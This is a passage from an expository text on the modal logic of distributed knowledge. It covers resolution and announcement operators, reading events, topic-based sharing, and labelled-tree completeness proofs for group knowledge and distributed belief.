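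A second reply concerns what Bob gives to Ann. In state 2, Bob knows no informative formula that he could tell her. He does not even know that he does not know the state to be 1, since in state 1 he would know it. So on the full-communication account too, the group does not know the state. In Crescenzi's model, however, Bob shares his entire knowledge operator, which specifies what he would know in each state, and Ann compares his present ignorance with it. A defender of the intersection account could say that this is new information for Ann, and that the model should represent it by giving her a relation that separates the two states. The intersection then yields the right answer. The alternative is to leave Ann's relation as it is and give the group a relation smaller than the intersection, so that the group can rule out a world that none of its members can.

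## What happens to distributed knowledge when agents share or receive information

The intersection and full-communication accounts both start from what the members of a group know before they share anything. A third view focuses on what they know afterwards. After pooling their information directly, the members know a basic proposition such as p exactly when it was distributed knowledge on the intersection account. This may not hold for statements about the members' own knowledge, because sharing can change whether those statements are true.

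Suppose agent a has passed an exam but has not looked up the result. Agent b has seen the list of people who passed and does not know whether a has looked. Let p stand for "a has passed". Three worlds are enough to describe this, and e1 is the actual one.

| World | Has a passed? | Has a looked? | a cannot rule out | b cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | yes | no | e1, e3 | e1, e2 |
| e2 | yes | yes | e2 | e1, e2 |
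| e3 | no | no | e1, e3 | e3 |

Logicians call the earlier sentence "p, and a does not know p", or p ∧ ¬K_a p, a Moore sentence, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. It is true only at e1, where neither agent knows it because a cannot exclude e3 and b cannot exclude e2. But e1 is the only world that neither agent can exclude, so the sentence is distributed knowledge between them. It also counts as distributed knowledge on the full-communication account, since each agent knows one half of it.

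If b now tells a about the list, a knows p, so the sentence "p, and a does not know p" is false. No other conversation could bring a to know the sentence either. If a knew it, a would both know p and, because only true things can be known, not know p.

Ågotnes and Wáng (2016) point out in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* that the truth clause evaluates φ in the original model, where nobody has said anything yet. D_G φ therefore means that the group's information implies that φ was true before any sharing. They call it a misconception to describe distributed knowledge as the knowledge that would emerge if the members could communicate, a common description that van Ditmarsch and colleagues also use. Galimullin and Kuijer, who evaluate φ before any sharing in all twelve of their variants, call distributed knowledge "backward-looking".

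Ågotnes and Wáng accept the standard definition as a description of the "wise man", an outsider who knows everything the members know. The wise man can know the Moore sentence because a stays ignorant. But to describe what the members themselves would know, we need an operator for the event of sharing. Dynamic epistemic logic studies such operators, the simplest of which describes a public announcement.

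### Public announcements

In a public announcement, a reliable source tells all the agents at once that φ is true. The update deletes every world where φ is false and leaves everything else as it was. The formula [φ]ψ means "if φ is true, then ψ is true after the announcement of φ". When φ is false, [φ]ψ counts as true because nobody could have truthfully announced φ.

The rule for distributed knowledge is:

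[φ] D_G ψ ↔ (φ → D_G [φ]ψ)

G knows ψ after φ is announced if and only if, when φ is true, G already knows that ψ will hold after the announcement.

If φ is false at a world w, both sides of the rule are true there by default. If φ is true at w, we can compare the two sides by looking at how the announcement changes the agents' relations. It doesn't help any agent distinguish between two worlds that both survive it, so each agent's new relation is the old one restricted to the φ-worlds, and the same holds for the intersection. The left side is therefore true at w exactly when ψ is true, in the smaller model, at every φ-world v with w ~G v. The right side is true at w exactly when [φ]ψ is true, in the original model, at every v with w ~G v. These conditions are equivalent because [φ]ψ is true by default at any v where φ is false, and at any other v it is true exactly when ψ is true there in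 the smaller model.

The exam example shows why the rule has [φ]ψ on the right and not simply ψ. Suppose someone announces the Moore sentence, m, at e1. Only e1 remains, and agent a now knows p there, so m is false. Hence [m]m is false at e1, and by the rule the group, which knew m before the announcement, does not know it afterwards.

Similar rules cover the other parts of the language. For a basic proposition, [φ]p amounts to φ → p, and other rules move an announcement inside "not" and "and". Logicians call these rules reduction axioms because applying them repeatedly turns any formula with announcements into an equivalent one without announcements. Announcements therefore add nothing to what the language of distributed knowledge can express, although they can make it much easier to say.

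The same group G appears on both sides of the rule. In particular, what a knows after an announcement depends on what a alone knew before it. This no longer holds when agents share information with one another.

### Resolution

Ågotnes and Wáng introduce an operator for complete sharing, which they call resolution. R_G φ means that φ is true after the members of G have shared all their information with one another. The update keeps all the worlds and changes only the relations:

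- If a belongs to G, a's new relation is ~G, the intersection of the members' old relations.
- If a does not belong to G, a's relation stays the same.

R_G φ is true at w exactly when φ is true at w in the updated model.

A meeting behind closed doors fits this definition. Everyone knows that the meeting is taking place, but outsiders do not hear what the members tell each other. Outsiders can still draw conclusions from the meeting. For example, if an outsider c knows that a knows p and that b knows p → q, then after a and b have met, c knows that they both know q.

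The meeting also affects other groups. The new relation of a group H is the intersection of its members' new relations. If nobody in H attended, this is still ~H. If at least one member attended, that member now has the relation ~G, while the members who stayed away keep their old relations. H's new relation is then the intersection of the old relations of everyone in G and H. So if one member of H attends, H as a group gains everything the participants knew.

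The axioms for resolution and distributed knowledge have the same two cases:

- R_G D_H φ ↔ D_{G∪H} R_G φ, if G and H have a member in common.
- R_G D_H φ ↔ D_H R_G φ, if they do not.

For the first axiom, R_G D_H φ is true at w if φ is true, in the updated model, at every world that H still cannot rule out. These are the worlds that G and H together could not rule out before the meeting. At each of them, φ is true in the updated model exactly when R_G φ is true in the original one. The proof of the second axiom is the same, except that ~H does not change. Resolution does not change the truth of basic propositions, so R_G p ↔ p, and R_G distributes over "and" and commutes with "not" unconditionally. We can therefore eliminate R_G from every formula, as with announcements.

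When H consists of a single member a of G, the first axiom becomes R_G K_a φ ↔ D_G R_G φ. After the meeting a knows φ if and only if the group already knew, by pooling its information, that φ would be true after the meeting. For a basic proposition this reduces to R_G K_a p ↔ D_G p. So the popular description of distributed knowledge is right about basic facts. For the Moore sentence, the axioms give:

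1. R_{a,b} K_a (p ∧ ¬K_a p)
2. ↔ D_{a,b} R_{a,b} (p ∧ ¬K_a p)
3. ↔ D_{a,b} (p ∧ ¬D_{a,b} p)

The last line is a contradiction, because it implies both D_{a,b} p and its negation. Ågotnes and Wáng write in their introduction that R_{a,b}(p ∧ ¬K_a p) is inconsistent even without the K_a in front. That seems to be a slip, because by their axioms the formula is equivalent to p ∧ ¬D_{a,b} p, which is true whenever p holds and the two agents cannot establish it even together.

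Resolution also shows when distributed knowledge can become common knowledge. After the meeting, all members of G have the same relation, ~G, which is transitive, so any state they can reach in several steps they can also reach in one. Common knowledge in G is then the same as the knowledge of any one member, which gives R_G C_G φ ↔ D_G R_G φ. The members can make φ common knowledge among themselves by sharing their information exactly when they already have distributed knowledge that φ would be true afterwards.

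### The four-world square after a meeting

In the four-world square, for every pair of different worlds, at least one agent can tell them apart. If a and b resolve their knowledge, every link between different worlds disappears, so each agent can then distinguish all four worlds. In the two-world model, the agents already have the same relation, so resolving their knowledge changes nothing.

| World | p | a cannot rule out before | a cannot rule out after | Does a know p after? |
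|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (square) | true | w1, v1 | w1 | yes |
| u (two-world model) | true | u, t | u, t | no |

Before the meeting, w1 and u satisfy the same formulas about individual and common knowledge. Afterwards, K_a p is true at w1 and false at u. Resolution can therefore turn bisimilar worlds into worlds that differ in what a single agent knows.

This is the main reason it is not enough to record the agents' relations only up to individual knowledge. Suppose we describe a state by listing every true formula about what individuals know, however deeply nested. The lists for w1 and u are the same before the meeting but different after it, so no rule can compute the new list from the old one. The missing information is whether D_{a,b} p was true before the meeting, since R_{a,b} K_a p is equivalent to D_{a,b} p. So once groups can meet, even someone who cares only about what individuals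 know has to keep track of distributed knowledge.

A supporter of the full-communication account could again object that a and b have no words for what they share here. Ågotnes and Wáng accept that one could define an "update by full communication", under which w1 and u would stay alike, and leave it for future work. But they point out that the two issues are independent. In the exam case, for example, the agents can express everything they know, and the Moore sentence still becomes false. The objection does limit the conclusion about the square to agents who can pool their information directly.

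Resolution does preserve collective bisimulation, which also compares what each group considers possible. Two worlds that are collectively bisimilar before resolution remain so afterwards, because every agent's or group's relation in the updated model is the relation of some group in the original model.

Announcements of formulas without D also leave bisimilar worlds bisimilar, because they delete corresponding worlds in both models. Announcing a formula with D can break this bisimilarity. For example, D_{a,b} p is true at w1 but false at u. Announcing it at w1 leaves only w1 and w2, and then a knows p.

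### What a group can achieve by talking in public

Resolution does not specify how the members of a group share information. In group announcement logic, they must do so through public announcements. The formula ⟨G⟩φ means that the members of G can each choose a formula they know so that φ is true after they announce all of these formulas. Ågotnes, Alechina and Galimullin (2021), in *Logics with Group Announcements and Distributed Knowledge*, looked for axioms connecting this ability with distributed knowledge.

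An obvious candidate is D_G φ → ⟨G⟩E_G φ: if φ is distributed knowledge, the members can talk until each of them knows it. The Moore sentence is a counterexample. So is plain p at w1 in the square, where no formula that either agent knows rules out a single world. Permitting the members to use D in what they announce does not help there, because w1 and w2 are collectively bisimilar and so even formulas with D cannot separate them. (In other models it does give a group more options.)

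The converse, ⟨G⟩E_G φ → D_G φ, also fails. In the exam example, b can announce p, and then both agents know that a knows p. But "a knows p" was false before, so it cannot have been distributed knowledge.

Ågotnes and colleagues do find conditions under which the first candidate holds. The model has to be finite, with all bisimilar worlds merged, and φ has to be positive, meaning that it can express that someone knows something but not that someone does not. In such a model, as in finite distinguishing models, the members can describe their possible worlds exactly, so when all have spoken, only the worlds in the intersection remain. Since φ was true at all of them, and positive formulas stay true when worlds are removed, every member now knows φ.

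Resolution and group announcements do not imply each other either. If b alone knows p, b can announce it and a will learn it, but resolution within a group containing only b changes nothing. Conversely, a and c may be able to share p privately while b stays ignorant, which no public announcement could achieve. Resolution can succeed where announcements fail even when all the agents take part. In the square, a learns p by resolution but not from anything the two agents can announce.

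Ågotnes and colleagues then prove more generally that the axioms for distributed knowledge and public announcements, combined with those for group announcements, form a complete system without any axiom linking D_G to ⟨G⟩. Some valid formulas contain both operators, but they all follow from the separate axioms. For example, ⟨G⟩D_G φ → D_G⟨G⟩φ is valid, which means that if G can make an announcement after which it knows φ, then G already knows that it can make φ true. The reverse implication can fail, because G may be unable to rule out several worlds that each require a different announcement.

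### Reading other agents' information

At a meeting, all agents share their information with one another. *Learning What Others Know* (Baltag and Smets, 2021) treats a more general case in which some agents gain access to the information of others, with or without permission. A reading map α describes such an event by assigning to each agent b the set α(b) of agents whose information b reads, which always includes b. If everyone knows who is reading whom, b's new relation is the intersection of the old relations of the agents in α(b).

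For a group H, let α(H) contain every agent whose information some member of H reads. The law for distributed knowledge is then:

[!α] D_H φ ↔ D_{α(H)} [!α]φ

Here [!α]φ means that φ is true after the event. Resolution in G is the special case in which each member of G reads the information of everyone in G, and everyone else reads only their own. If H overlaps G, then α(H) is G∪H, and otherwise it is H, so this law yields both axioms for resolution.

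One of their examples has the same structure as the two coins. Agent a sees the first coin, b sees the second, and c knows only whether they match. If b shows the second coin to everybody, a and c each learn how both coins landed, but b learns nothing. After a resolution, all three would have known how both coins landed, so it matters who shares with whom.

Reading maps also make successive events easy to describe. Suppose a and b meet, and then b and c meet. At the end, b and c have the information of all three, while a has only that of a and b. No single meeting has this result, so two successive resolutions are not always equivalent to a single resolution. But the two meetings are equivalent to a single reading event in which a reads b, and b and c each read all three. In general, any two successive reading events are equivalent to a single reading event.

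Baltag and Smets argue that we cannot always replace such events with ordinary announcements of what the agents read. Suppose a's password is a number, and a shows it to b while c watches from too far away to read it. Then a has communicated one sentence, "the password is n". But c has to consider a different sentence for every number, so from c's point of view, a could have made any of infinitely many announcements.

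Baltag and Smets also add formulas that compare groups, such as "B knows at least as much as C". This is true at a world if B can rule out every world that C can rule out. After the event, the comparison holds between B and C exactly when it held between α(B) and α(C) before it. *Group Knowledge of Hypothetical Values* (2025) extends the approach to data. An agent who gains access to another's knowledge base ends up with what was distributed knowledge between the two. There is a complete and decidable logic for such exchanges when the agents may also know the values of variables.

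Common knowledge is harder to treat. Take three worlds, x, y and z, with p true only at y. Agents a and c confuse x with y, and b and d confuse y with z. If a meets b while c meets d, all four can tell every world apart, so p becomes common knowledge among them at y, although no one from the first pair has spoken to anyone from the second. To predict this, each pair must have distributed knowledge of p, distributed knowledge that the other pair has it, and so on without end. Baltag and Smets call this common distributed knowledge and use it to obtain a reduction law that ordinary common knowledge lacks.

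Baltag and Smets also criticise the rule that Ågotnes and Wáng use to prove statements about common knowledge after a resolution. The rule requires each agent to know an auxiliary formula individually. After the event, however, an agent b has only the uncertainty of the group α(b), so it should be enough for that group to have distributed knowledge of the formula. Baltag and Smets think the rule is sound but too weak for completeness, and they report a gap in the completeness proof.

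#### When others do not notice

So far, everyone has known who was sharing or reading. To handle secret events, Baltag and Smets represent the possible events in a separate model. Suppose b secretly looks at a's coin in the square. The possible events are "b looks" and "nothing happens", and b knows which is taking place but a does not. A state after the event is a pair of a world and an event. An agent cannot tell two such pairs apart if it cannot tell the events apart and, even with all the information it read during the event, could not tell the worlds apart. If the actual world is w1, b now knows that the coins match. Agent a still does not know this, and does not know whether b does.

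Balbiani and colleagues study resolution on the same assumption, that agents do not notice meetings they do not attend, and report that the axioms linking resolution to distributed knowledge then fail. For example, suppose c knows that a knows p and that b knows p → q. Then c knows that if a and b were to meet, a would know q, so K_c R_{a,b} K_a q is true. But if a and b do meet and c does not notice, c still considers it possible that no meeting has taken place, and so does not know that a knows q. This makes R_{a,b} K_c K_a q false, although the two formulas should be equivalent under the second axiom for resolution. Evaluating formulas in this setting requires keeping the history of past meetings along with the world, since what an agent knows depends on which meetings it attended.

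### Sharing only what concerns one topic

Agents who negotiate or compete will seldom want to share everything. Galimullin and Velázquez-Quesada, in *Topic-Based Communication Between Agents*, study an update in which the members of a group S tell everybody all they know about one topic. The topic is a formula χ, and discussing χ is the same as discussing its negation. The update removes an agent's link between two worlds only if both of these conditions hold:

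- χ is true at one of the worlds and false at the other.
- Some member of S can tell the two worlds apart.

In the square, suppose a and b discuss p. Each link connects a p-world to a world where p is false, and the agent without that link can tell the two apart, so all four links disappear, as in a resolution. In the two-world model, the link between u and t stays because neither agent can contribute anything. So this update also separates worlds that agree on all individual knowledge.

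The axiom for distributed knowledge has two parts. After the discussion, G knows φ if and only if both of the following were true before it:

- S and G together knew that φ would be true after the discussion.
- G alone would have known this if it had been told whether χ is true.

The second part is there because the discussion keeps the links between worlds that agree on χ, even where a member of S could have removed them.

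This can make positive introspection fail. Suppose only p is true at x, both p and q are true at y, and neither is true at z. Agent a cannot tell any of the three worlds apart, while b can tell z from the other two. The agents discuss whether p and q have the same truth value, which is the case at y and z but not at x. Agent a's link between x and z disappears because b can separate these worlds and they differ on the topic. The link between x and y stays because b cannot separate them, and the link between y and z stays because they agree on the topic. At x, a now knows p but still considers y possible, and at y a would not know p because z would still be possible. So at x, a knows p without knowing that a knows it.

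No public announcement could do this, because announcements keep relations transitive. Conversely, an announcement can tell the agents something that none of them knew, which no discussion among them can do. Galimullin and Velázquez-Quesada avoid the problem with introspection by not requiring the agents' relations to be equivalence relations. Dropping that requirement is a considerable drawback if the relations are meant to represent knowledge, and it is not necessary for resolution.

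They also ask what a group could achieve if it were free to choose its topic, and give an algorithm for deciding this in any finite model. The algorithm merges bisimilar worlds only to keep track of which worlds no topic can separate, and evaluates the formulas in the original model. Such algorithms for several related logics work with the merged model instead, but that would give wrong answers here because merging can change what is distributed knowledge, as it does in the square.

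## Why the usual construction fails for groups and how a labelled tree repairs it

Merging worlds that agree on individual knowledge can change what a group knows, as in the four-world square. The canonical model has only one world for each full description, so it can have the same effect without an explicit merging step. The completeness proof for individual knowledge therefore does not carry over to distributed knowledge.

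### Two descriptions taken from the square

In the canonical model, a maximal consistent set V stands in a's relation to W if W contains every formula φ for which K_a φ is in V. Under the S5 axioms, this holds exactly when V and W contain the same formulas of the form K_a φ. Suppose first that V stands in a's relation to W. If K_a φ is in V, then K_a K_a φ is too, by positive introspection, so K_a φ is in W. If K_a φ is not in V, then K_a ¬K_a φ is in V by negative introspection, so ¬K_a φ is in W. Conversely, suppose V and W contain the same K_a-formulas. If K_a φ is in V, then it is also in W, so φ is in W by the truth axiom.

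Now let Γ be the set of all formulas true at w1 in the square, including formulas with D, and let Δ be the set of all formulas true at v1. Both sets are maximal and consistent. If we exchange w1 with w2 and v1 with v2, the square does not change: p stays true at the same pair of worlds, and every link of a or b becomes another link of the same agent. So Γ is also the set of formulas true at w2, and Δ the set of formulas true at v2. It follows that:

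1. Γ and Δ contain the same K_a-formulas, because a cannot tell w1 from v1.
2. Γ and Δ contain the same K_b-formulas, because b cannot tell w2 from v1.
3. D_{a,b} p is in Γ, because w1 is the only world that neither agent can rule out at w1. But p is not in Δ.

By the first two points, both agents' relations link Γ to Δ, so their intersection does too. Since p is false at Δ, D_{a,b} p is false at Γ in the canonical model. Yet D_{a,b} p belongs to Γ, so the truth lemma fails. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) states the general problem that two maximal consistent sets can match on everything a knows and everything b knows, yet differ on what a and b know together.

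Only one half of the truth lemma fails. We can define a relation for each group G from the D_G-formulas, just as we define a's relation from the K_a-formulas. Wáng and Ågotnes (2020), in *Simpler completeness proofs for modal logics with intersection*, point out that this group relation is always contained in the intersection of the members' relations but may not equal it. It is contained there because a group knows at least as much as each of its members, so if W contains everything that G knows according to V, it also contains everything that each member knows. If D_G φ is missing from V, the usual argument therefore still finds a W where φ is false and which no member of G can rule out. The other half fails because of pairs such as Γ and Δ, which are in the intersection but not in the group relation. These pairs add uncertainty, so G may not know φ at V in the canonical model even though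 V contains D_G φ.

Starting from Γ, the construction gives the two-world model again. Any maximal consistent set W other than Γ and Δ lacks some formula γ from Γ and some formula δ from Δ. At w1, agent a considers only w1 and v1 possible, and γ ∨ δ is true at both, so Γ contains K_a(γ ∨ δ). But W contains neither γ nor δ, so it cannot contain γ ∨ δ, and a can rule out W at Γ. The same argument works for b, and for both agents at Δ. Only Γ and Δ are therefore reachable from Γ, and neither agent can tell them apart.

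Choosing different relations for a and b would not help. Γ contains ¬K_a p, so at Γ there must be a state where p is false that a cannot rule out. Its description must contain everything that a knows according to Γ, which leaves only Δ. There must likewise be a state where p is false that b cannot rule out, and its description must also be Δ. If only one state has that description, neither agent can rule it out, so D_{a,b} p is false at Γ. Every model of Γ must therefore contain at least two states described by Δ, one for each agent. In the square, these are v1 and v2.

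### No axiom can force the relations to match

There is no extra axiom that holds when the group relation equals the intersection and fails when it is smaller. The square can be used to prove this too.

A frame consists of a model's worlds and relations, without the valuation. A formula is valid on a frame if it is true at every world under every valuation. We consider two frames, each with a relation for a, one for b and one for the group {a, b}.

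- The first is the square. The group relation links each world only to itself, so it equals the intersection.
- The second has two worlds, u and t, which neither a nor b can tell apart. Here too the group relation links each world only to itself. But the intersection also links u to t, so the group relation is too small.

The earlier bisimulation maps w1 and w2 to u, and v1 and v2 to t, so each agent's steps match in both directions. The group's steps match too, because in both frames the group relation links each world only to itself. Logicians call a map that matches steps in this way a bounded morphism.

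Suppose a formula is false somewhere on the two-world frame under some valuation. We can copy this valuation to the square by making each basic proposition true at a world exactly when it is true at the world's image. Each world then agrees with its image on every formula, by the same proof as for bisimilar worlds, with the group treated as one more agent. The formula is therefore also false somewhere on the square. It follows that any formula valid whenever the group relation equals the intersection is also valid on the two-world frame, where the group relation and the intersection differ.

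*Representation of lattice frames* (2018) uses the same method to show that no set of modal axioms can express a related condition, namely that two orderings overlap only where a world is related to itself. In its example, one ordering leads from x to y and the other from x to z. A bounded morphism that sends y and z to a single world makes the two orderings coincide, which violates the condition.

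Balbiani and colleagues use a more general result about frames in which each group has its own equivalence relation and adding members to a group can only shrink its relation. The formulas valid on all these frames are exactly those valid on the frames where every group's relation is the intersection of its members' relations. Since new axioms cannot remove the unwanted links, logicians have to change how they construct the states.

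### States as paths

A labelled tree lets several states share a description and distinguishes them by their paths from the root. *Together We Know How to Achieve* (2017) uses a tree with maximal consistent sets at its nodes and coalitions on its edges. Naumov and Tao (2019), in *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games*, call such a structure the Tree of Knowledge. Wáng and Ågotnes developed a version that works for several logics and builds the tree directly, whereas older proofs first construct another model, then unravel and fold it.

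A state is a finite sequence ⟨Φ0, I0, Φ1, I1, …, Φn⟩ with these properties:

- Each Φk is a maximal consistent set.
- Each Ik is a non-empty group of agents.
- If D_I φ is in Φk, where I is the group Ik, then φ is in the next set, Φk+1.

By the last condition, a group may label a step only if everything the group knows before the step is true afterwards. The shortest states, such as ⟨Φ0⟩, consist of a single set and no steps.

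Draw an edge from each state to every state that extends it by one group and one set, and label the edge with that group. An edge *carries* an agent if the agent belongs to its label. Write tail(s) for the last set in the state s, and call the path through the tree from one state to another the route between them. The rest of the model is then easy to define:

- A basic proposition is true at s exactly when it belongs to tail(s).
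- s ~a t holds exactly when every edge on the route between s and t carries a.

The construction has no separate relation for groups. As in any other model on the intersection account, s ~G t means that s ~a t for every a in G.

Wáng and Ågotnes let the first set vary, which gives one tree for each maximal consistent set, and no agent's relation connects different trees. Naumov and Tao fix the first set and work with a single tree. They also allow the empty coalition, whose relation links any two states because it has no members who could tell them apart. This works in a single tree because the empty coalition is a subset of every label. With several trees, the relation would link states whose descriptions disagree about what the empty coalition knows.

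The labels can contain data variables instead of agents, as in *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (2025). Two worlds are then indistinguishable by a variable if every edge on the path between them has that variable in its label. The paper traces the idea of the tree back to a completeness proof for distributed knowledge.

### From single edges to completeness

The proof for S5 has six steps.

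**Each agent's relation is an equivalence relation.** The route from a state to itself has no edges, so ~a is reflexive. The route from t to s is the route from s to t in reverse, so ~a is symmetric. For transitivity, suppose that s ~a t and t ~a u. Then every edge on the path from s to t and on to u carries a. Removing any backtracking from this path leaves the route from s to u, whose edges therefore all carry a, so s ~a u.

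**Group knowledge carries across edges.** Let t extend s by one edge with label I, and let G be a group contained in I. Then D_G φ is in tail(s) exactly when it is in tail(t). Suppose first that it is in tail(s):

1. D_G D_G φ is in tail(s), by positive introspection.
2. D_I D_G φ is in tail(s), because I contains G and larger groups know at least as much.
3. D_G φ is in tail(t), by the condition on edges.

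Now suppose that D_G φ is not in tail(s):

1. ¬D_G φ is in tail(s), because the set is maximal.
2. D_G ¬D_G φ is in tail(s), by negative introspection.
3. D_I ¬D_G φ is in tail(s), again because I contains G.
4. ¬D_G φ is in tail(t), by the condition on edges, so D_G φ is not in tail(t).

The condition on edges concerns only the direction from s to t, but the result lets us move D_G-formulas in both directions.

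**The members' links use the same edges.** Suppose that s ~G t. Then for every member a of G, there is a route between s and t whose edge labels all contain a. Because a tree has no cycles, this route is the same for every member, so every label on it contains all of G. By the previous step, tail(s) and tail(t) contain the same D_G-formulas. If D_G φ is in tail(s), it is therefore also in tail(t), and by the truth axiom φ is in tail(t) too.

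In the canonical model, the link between Γ and Δ for a is independent of the link for b, so the existence of both does not show that the pair {a, b} could label a step from Γ to Δ. In the tree, however, two members of a group can both be unable to tell two states apart only if the edges connecting those states carry both members.

If D_G φ is not in tail(s), then there is a state t such that s ~G t and φ is not in tail(t) (the existence lemma). The argument for individual knowledge, with D_G in place of K_a, gives a maximal consistent set Φ that contains ¬φ and every ψ for which D_G ψ is in tail(s). Let t be s extended by the group G and the set Φ. The new edge satisfies the condition on edges and its label includes every member of G, so s ~G t. Since tail(t) is Φ, which is consistent and contains ¬φ, φ is not in tail(t).

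This step is why the labels must be groups. If each edge carried only one agent, no two different states would be indistinguishable to both a and b. Every group with at least two members would then know everything that is true, even if it knows little according to the descriptions.

In the tree, the truth lemma is that a formula is true at s exactly when it belongs to tail(s). The proof is by induction, as in the canonical model, and only the step for D_G ψ differs. If D_G ψ is in tail(s), then ψ is in tail(t) for every t with s ~G t. By the induction hypothesis, ψ is true at all these states, so D_G ψ is true at s. If D_G ψ is not in tail(s), then by the existence lemma there is a state t with s ~G t where ψ is false, so D_G ψ is false at s. The same step covers K_a ψ, because K_a is D_{a}.

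**The axioms are complete.** Suppose φ cannot be derived from a set Σ of premises, which may be infinite. Then Σ together with ¬φ is consistent, and we can extend it to a maximal consistent set Ψ. By the truth lemma, all the premises are true at the state ⟨Ψ⟩ and φ is false there. So φ does not follow from Σ. This is called strong completeness because it covers infinite sets of premises as well as single formulas. It fails when common knowledge is added, and for that case Wáng and Ågotnes restrict the descriptions to finite sets of formulas.

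### Γ and Δ in the tree

In the problematic example above, either {a} or {b} can label a step from the state ⟨Γ⟩ to a state with description Δ, because Δ contains everything that each agent knows according to Γ. The group {a, b} cannot label such a step, because D_{a,b} p is in Γ but p is not in Δ. The a-step and the b-step therefore lead to different states with the same description.

| State | p | Can a tell it from ⟨Γ⟩? | Can b tell it from ⟨Γ⟩? |
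|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨Γ⟩ | true | no | no |
| ⟨Γ, {a}, Δ⟩ | false | no | yes |
| ⟨Γ, {b}, Δ⟩ | false | yes | no |
| ⟨Γ, {a}, Δ, {b}, Γ⟩ | true | yes | yes |
| ⟨Γ, {a, b}, Γ⟩ | true | no | no |

Agent a cannot rule out ⟨Γ, {a}, Δ⟩, and b cannot rule out ⟨Γ, {b}, Δ⟩, so neither knows p. But to reach a state that neither can rule out, we may use only edges that carry both agents. At w1, everything that is true is distributed knowledge between a and b, so such an edge from Γ can lead only to Γ itself. All the states that a and b together cannot rule out are therefore copies of Γ. Since p is true at each of them, D_{a,b} p is true at ⟨Γ⟩, as it should be.

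The first four rows correspond to w1, v1, v2 and w2, in that order. If we walk round the square from w1 through v1, w2 and v2, we return to w1 after four steps. The corresponding walk in the tree ends at a new copy of Γ, and we can continue it forever without returning to an earlier state. So the tree is infinite, although four worlds were enough to satisfy Γ. It also contains redundant states, such as the copy of Γ in the last row. The tree is a good tool for proving completeness, but its size and redundancy make it hard to use for calculating what a particular group knows.

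The tree also distinguishes the square from the two-world model. Let Γ′ and Δ′ be the sets of formulas true at u and t. Γ and Γ′ agree on every formula about individual knowledge, but D_{a,b} p is not in Γ′. Neither agent can rule out t at u, so everything the pair knows at u is true at t. The group {a, b} can therefore label a step from Γ′ to Δ′, which leads to a state where p is false and which neither agent can rule out. Both trees have separate steps for a and for b to states where p is false, but only the tree for the two-world model has a step labelled {a, b} to such a state.

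### Weaker assumptions about the agents

The S5 proof assumes that agents know only true things and have full introspection. Wáng and Ågotnes keep the same states and labels for five weaker logics and change only how the edges determine each agent's relation. With fewer assumptions, K_a φ may mean "a believes φ" or be unrelated to knowledge. In knowledge representation, for example, logicians use versions of K and S4 in which the relations stand for roles that connect objects.

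The traditional names of the logics are unrelated to the names of agents or operators. In the table, "one step" from s to t means that t extends s by one edge that carries a. All six systems include distribution and necessitation for D_G and the two axioms that connect groups to one another.

| Logic | Condition on each agent's relation | a's relation leads from s to t if | Further axioms for D_G |
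|---|---|---|---|
| K | none | t is one step from s | none |
| D | some world is always possible | t is one step from s | none |
| T | reflexive | t = s, or t is one step from s | truth |
| B | reflexive, symmetric | t = s, or either is one step from the other | truth; ¬φ → D_G ¬D_G φ |
| S4 | reflexive, transitive | t extends s by any number of edges (or none), all carrying a | truth; positive introspection |
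| S5 | equivalence relation | every edge on the route between s and t carries a | truth; negative introspection |

The existence lemma needs no change, because in all six logics one new edge labelled G leads to a state that every member of G considers possible. The change is in the proof that if D_G φ is in tail(s), then φ is in tail(t) for every t that all members of G consider possible at s.

In K and D, a single edge leads from s to t, and its label I contains G. So D_I φ is also in tail(s), and φ is in tail(t) by the condition on edges. T adds the case t = s, which the truth axiom covers.

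B also allows steps back towards the root. Suppose an edge leads from t to s, its label I contains G, and D_G φ is in tail(s) but φ is not in tail(t). Then ¬φ is in tail(t), and by the axiom in the table, D_G ¬D_G φ is also in tail(t). Since I contains G, tail(t) also contains D_I ¬D_G φ. The condition on edges then puts ¬D_G φ in tail(s), which contradicts the assumption that D_G φ is in tail(s).

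In S4, the path from s to t may have several edges, all leading away from the root. Positive introspection carries D_G φ along each edge, and the truth axiom then gives φ at t. In S5, the path may also go back to a fork and continue along another branch, so the proof needs negative introspection as well.

Wáng and Ågotnes knew of no earlier completeness results for D or B with intersections. *Epistemic Logic over Similarity Graphs* (2023) has since used the direct construction for K and for KB, whose relations are symmetric but need not be reflexive. A main advantage of the method is that much of the proof stays the same across logics, but anyone adapting it still has to check that the axioms can carry group knowledge along every route the new relations allow.

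### Two believers who contradict each other

The logic D requires every agent to consider some world possible, so it includes the axiom K_a φ → ¬K_a ¬φ, which means that no agent believes both a statement and its negation. The corresponding axiom for groups, D_G φ → ¬D_G ¬φ, is not in the table because it is not valid.

Suppose a believes that the last train has left (p) and b believes that it has not. Take three worlds: the actual world x, a world y where p is true and a world z where p is false. At every world, a considers only y possible and b considers only z possible. Both agents have consistent beliefs and full introspection about them, but no world is possible for both, so the intersection of their relations is empty. Every φ is then true at every world in the intersection, because there is no world there where it could be false. The group therefore has distributed belief in every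 statement, including p, ¬p and contradictions.

The axioms give the same result. If a believes p and b believes ¬p, the group {a, b} believes both, because a group believes everything its subgroups believe. An axiom that ruled this out would imply that b never believes ¬p when a believes p, so no two agents could disagree.

The tree represents the conflict correctly. Let Φ describe the actual world. An edge from Φ that carries a leads only to sets that contain p, and one that carries b leads only to sets that contain ¬p. An edge that carries both would have to lead to a set containing both formulas, but no consistent set does. So there is no such edge, and the pair's relation is empty at Φ. The existence lemma does not require such an edge, since it applies only to formulas that the group does not believe, and here the group believes every formula.

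Knowledge cannot conflict in this way, because people can know only truths, and truths do not contradict one another. Reflexivity ensures that every agent considers the actual world possible, so it is always in the intersection. Intersection also preserves symmetry and transitivity. Of the conditions in the table, only the requirement that some world be possible can be lost when passing from the members to the group.

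*A Modal Logic Framework for Multi-agent Belief Fusion* accepts this and assumes that individual beliefs are consistent, but not that collective beliefs are. *Group Belief* (2020) reports confusion in the literature about which axioms are sound for distributed belief when each agent's beliefs are consistent and introspective, as in the train example. It gives a sound list of axioms with a detailed completeness proof, and says that it found no earlier proof of this kind.

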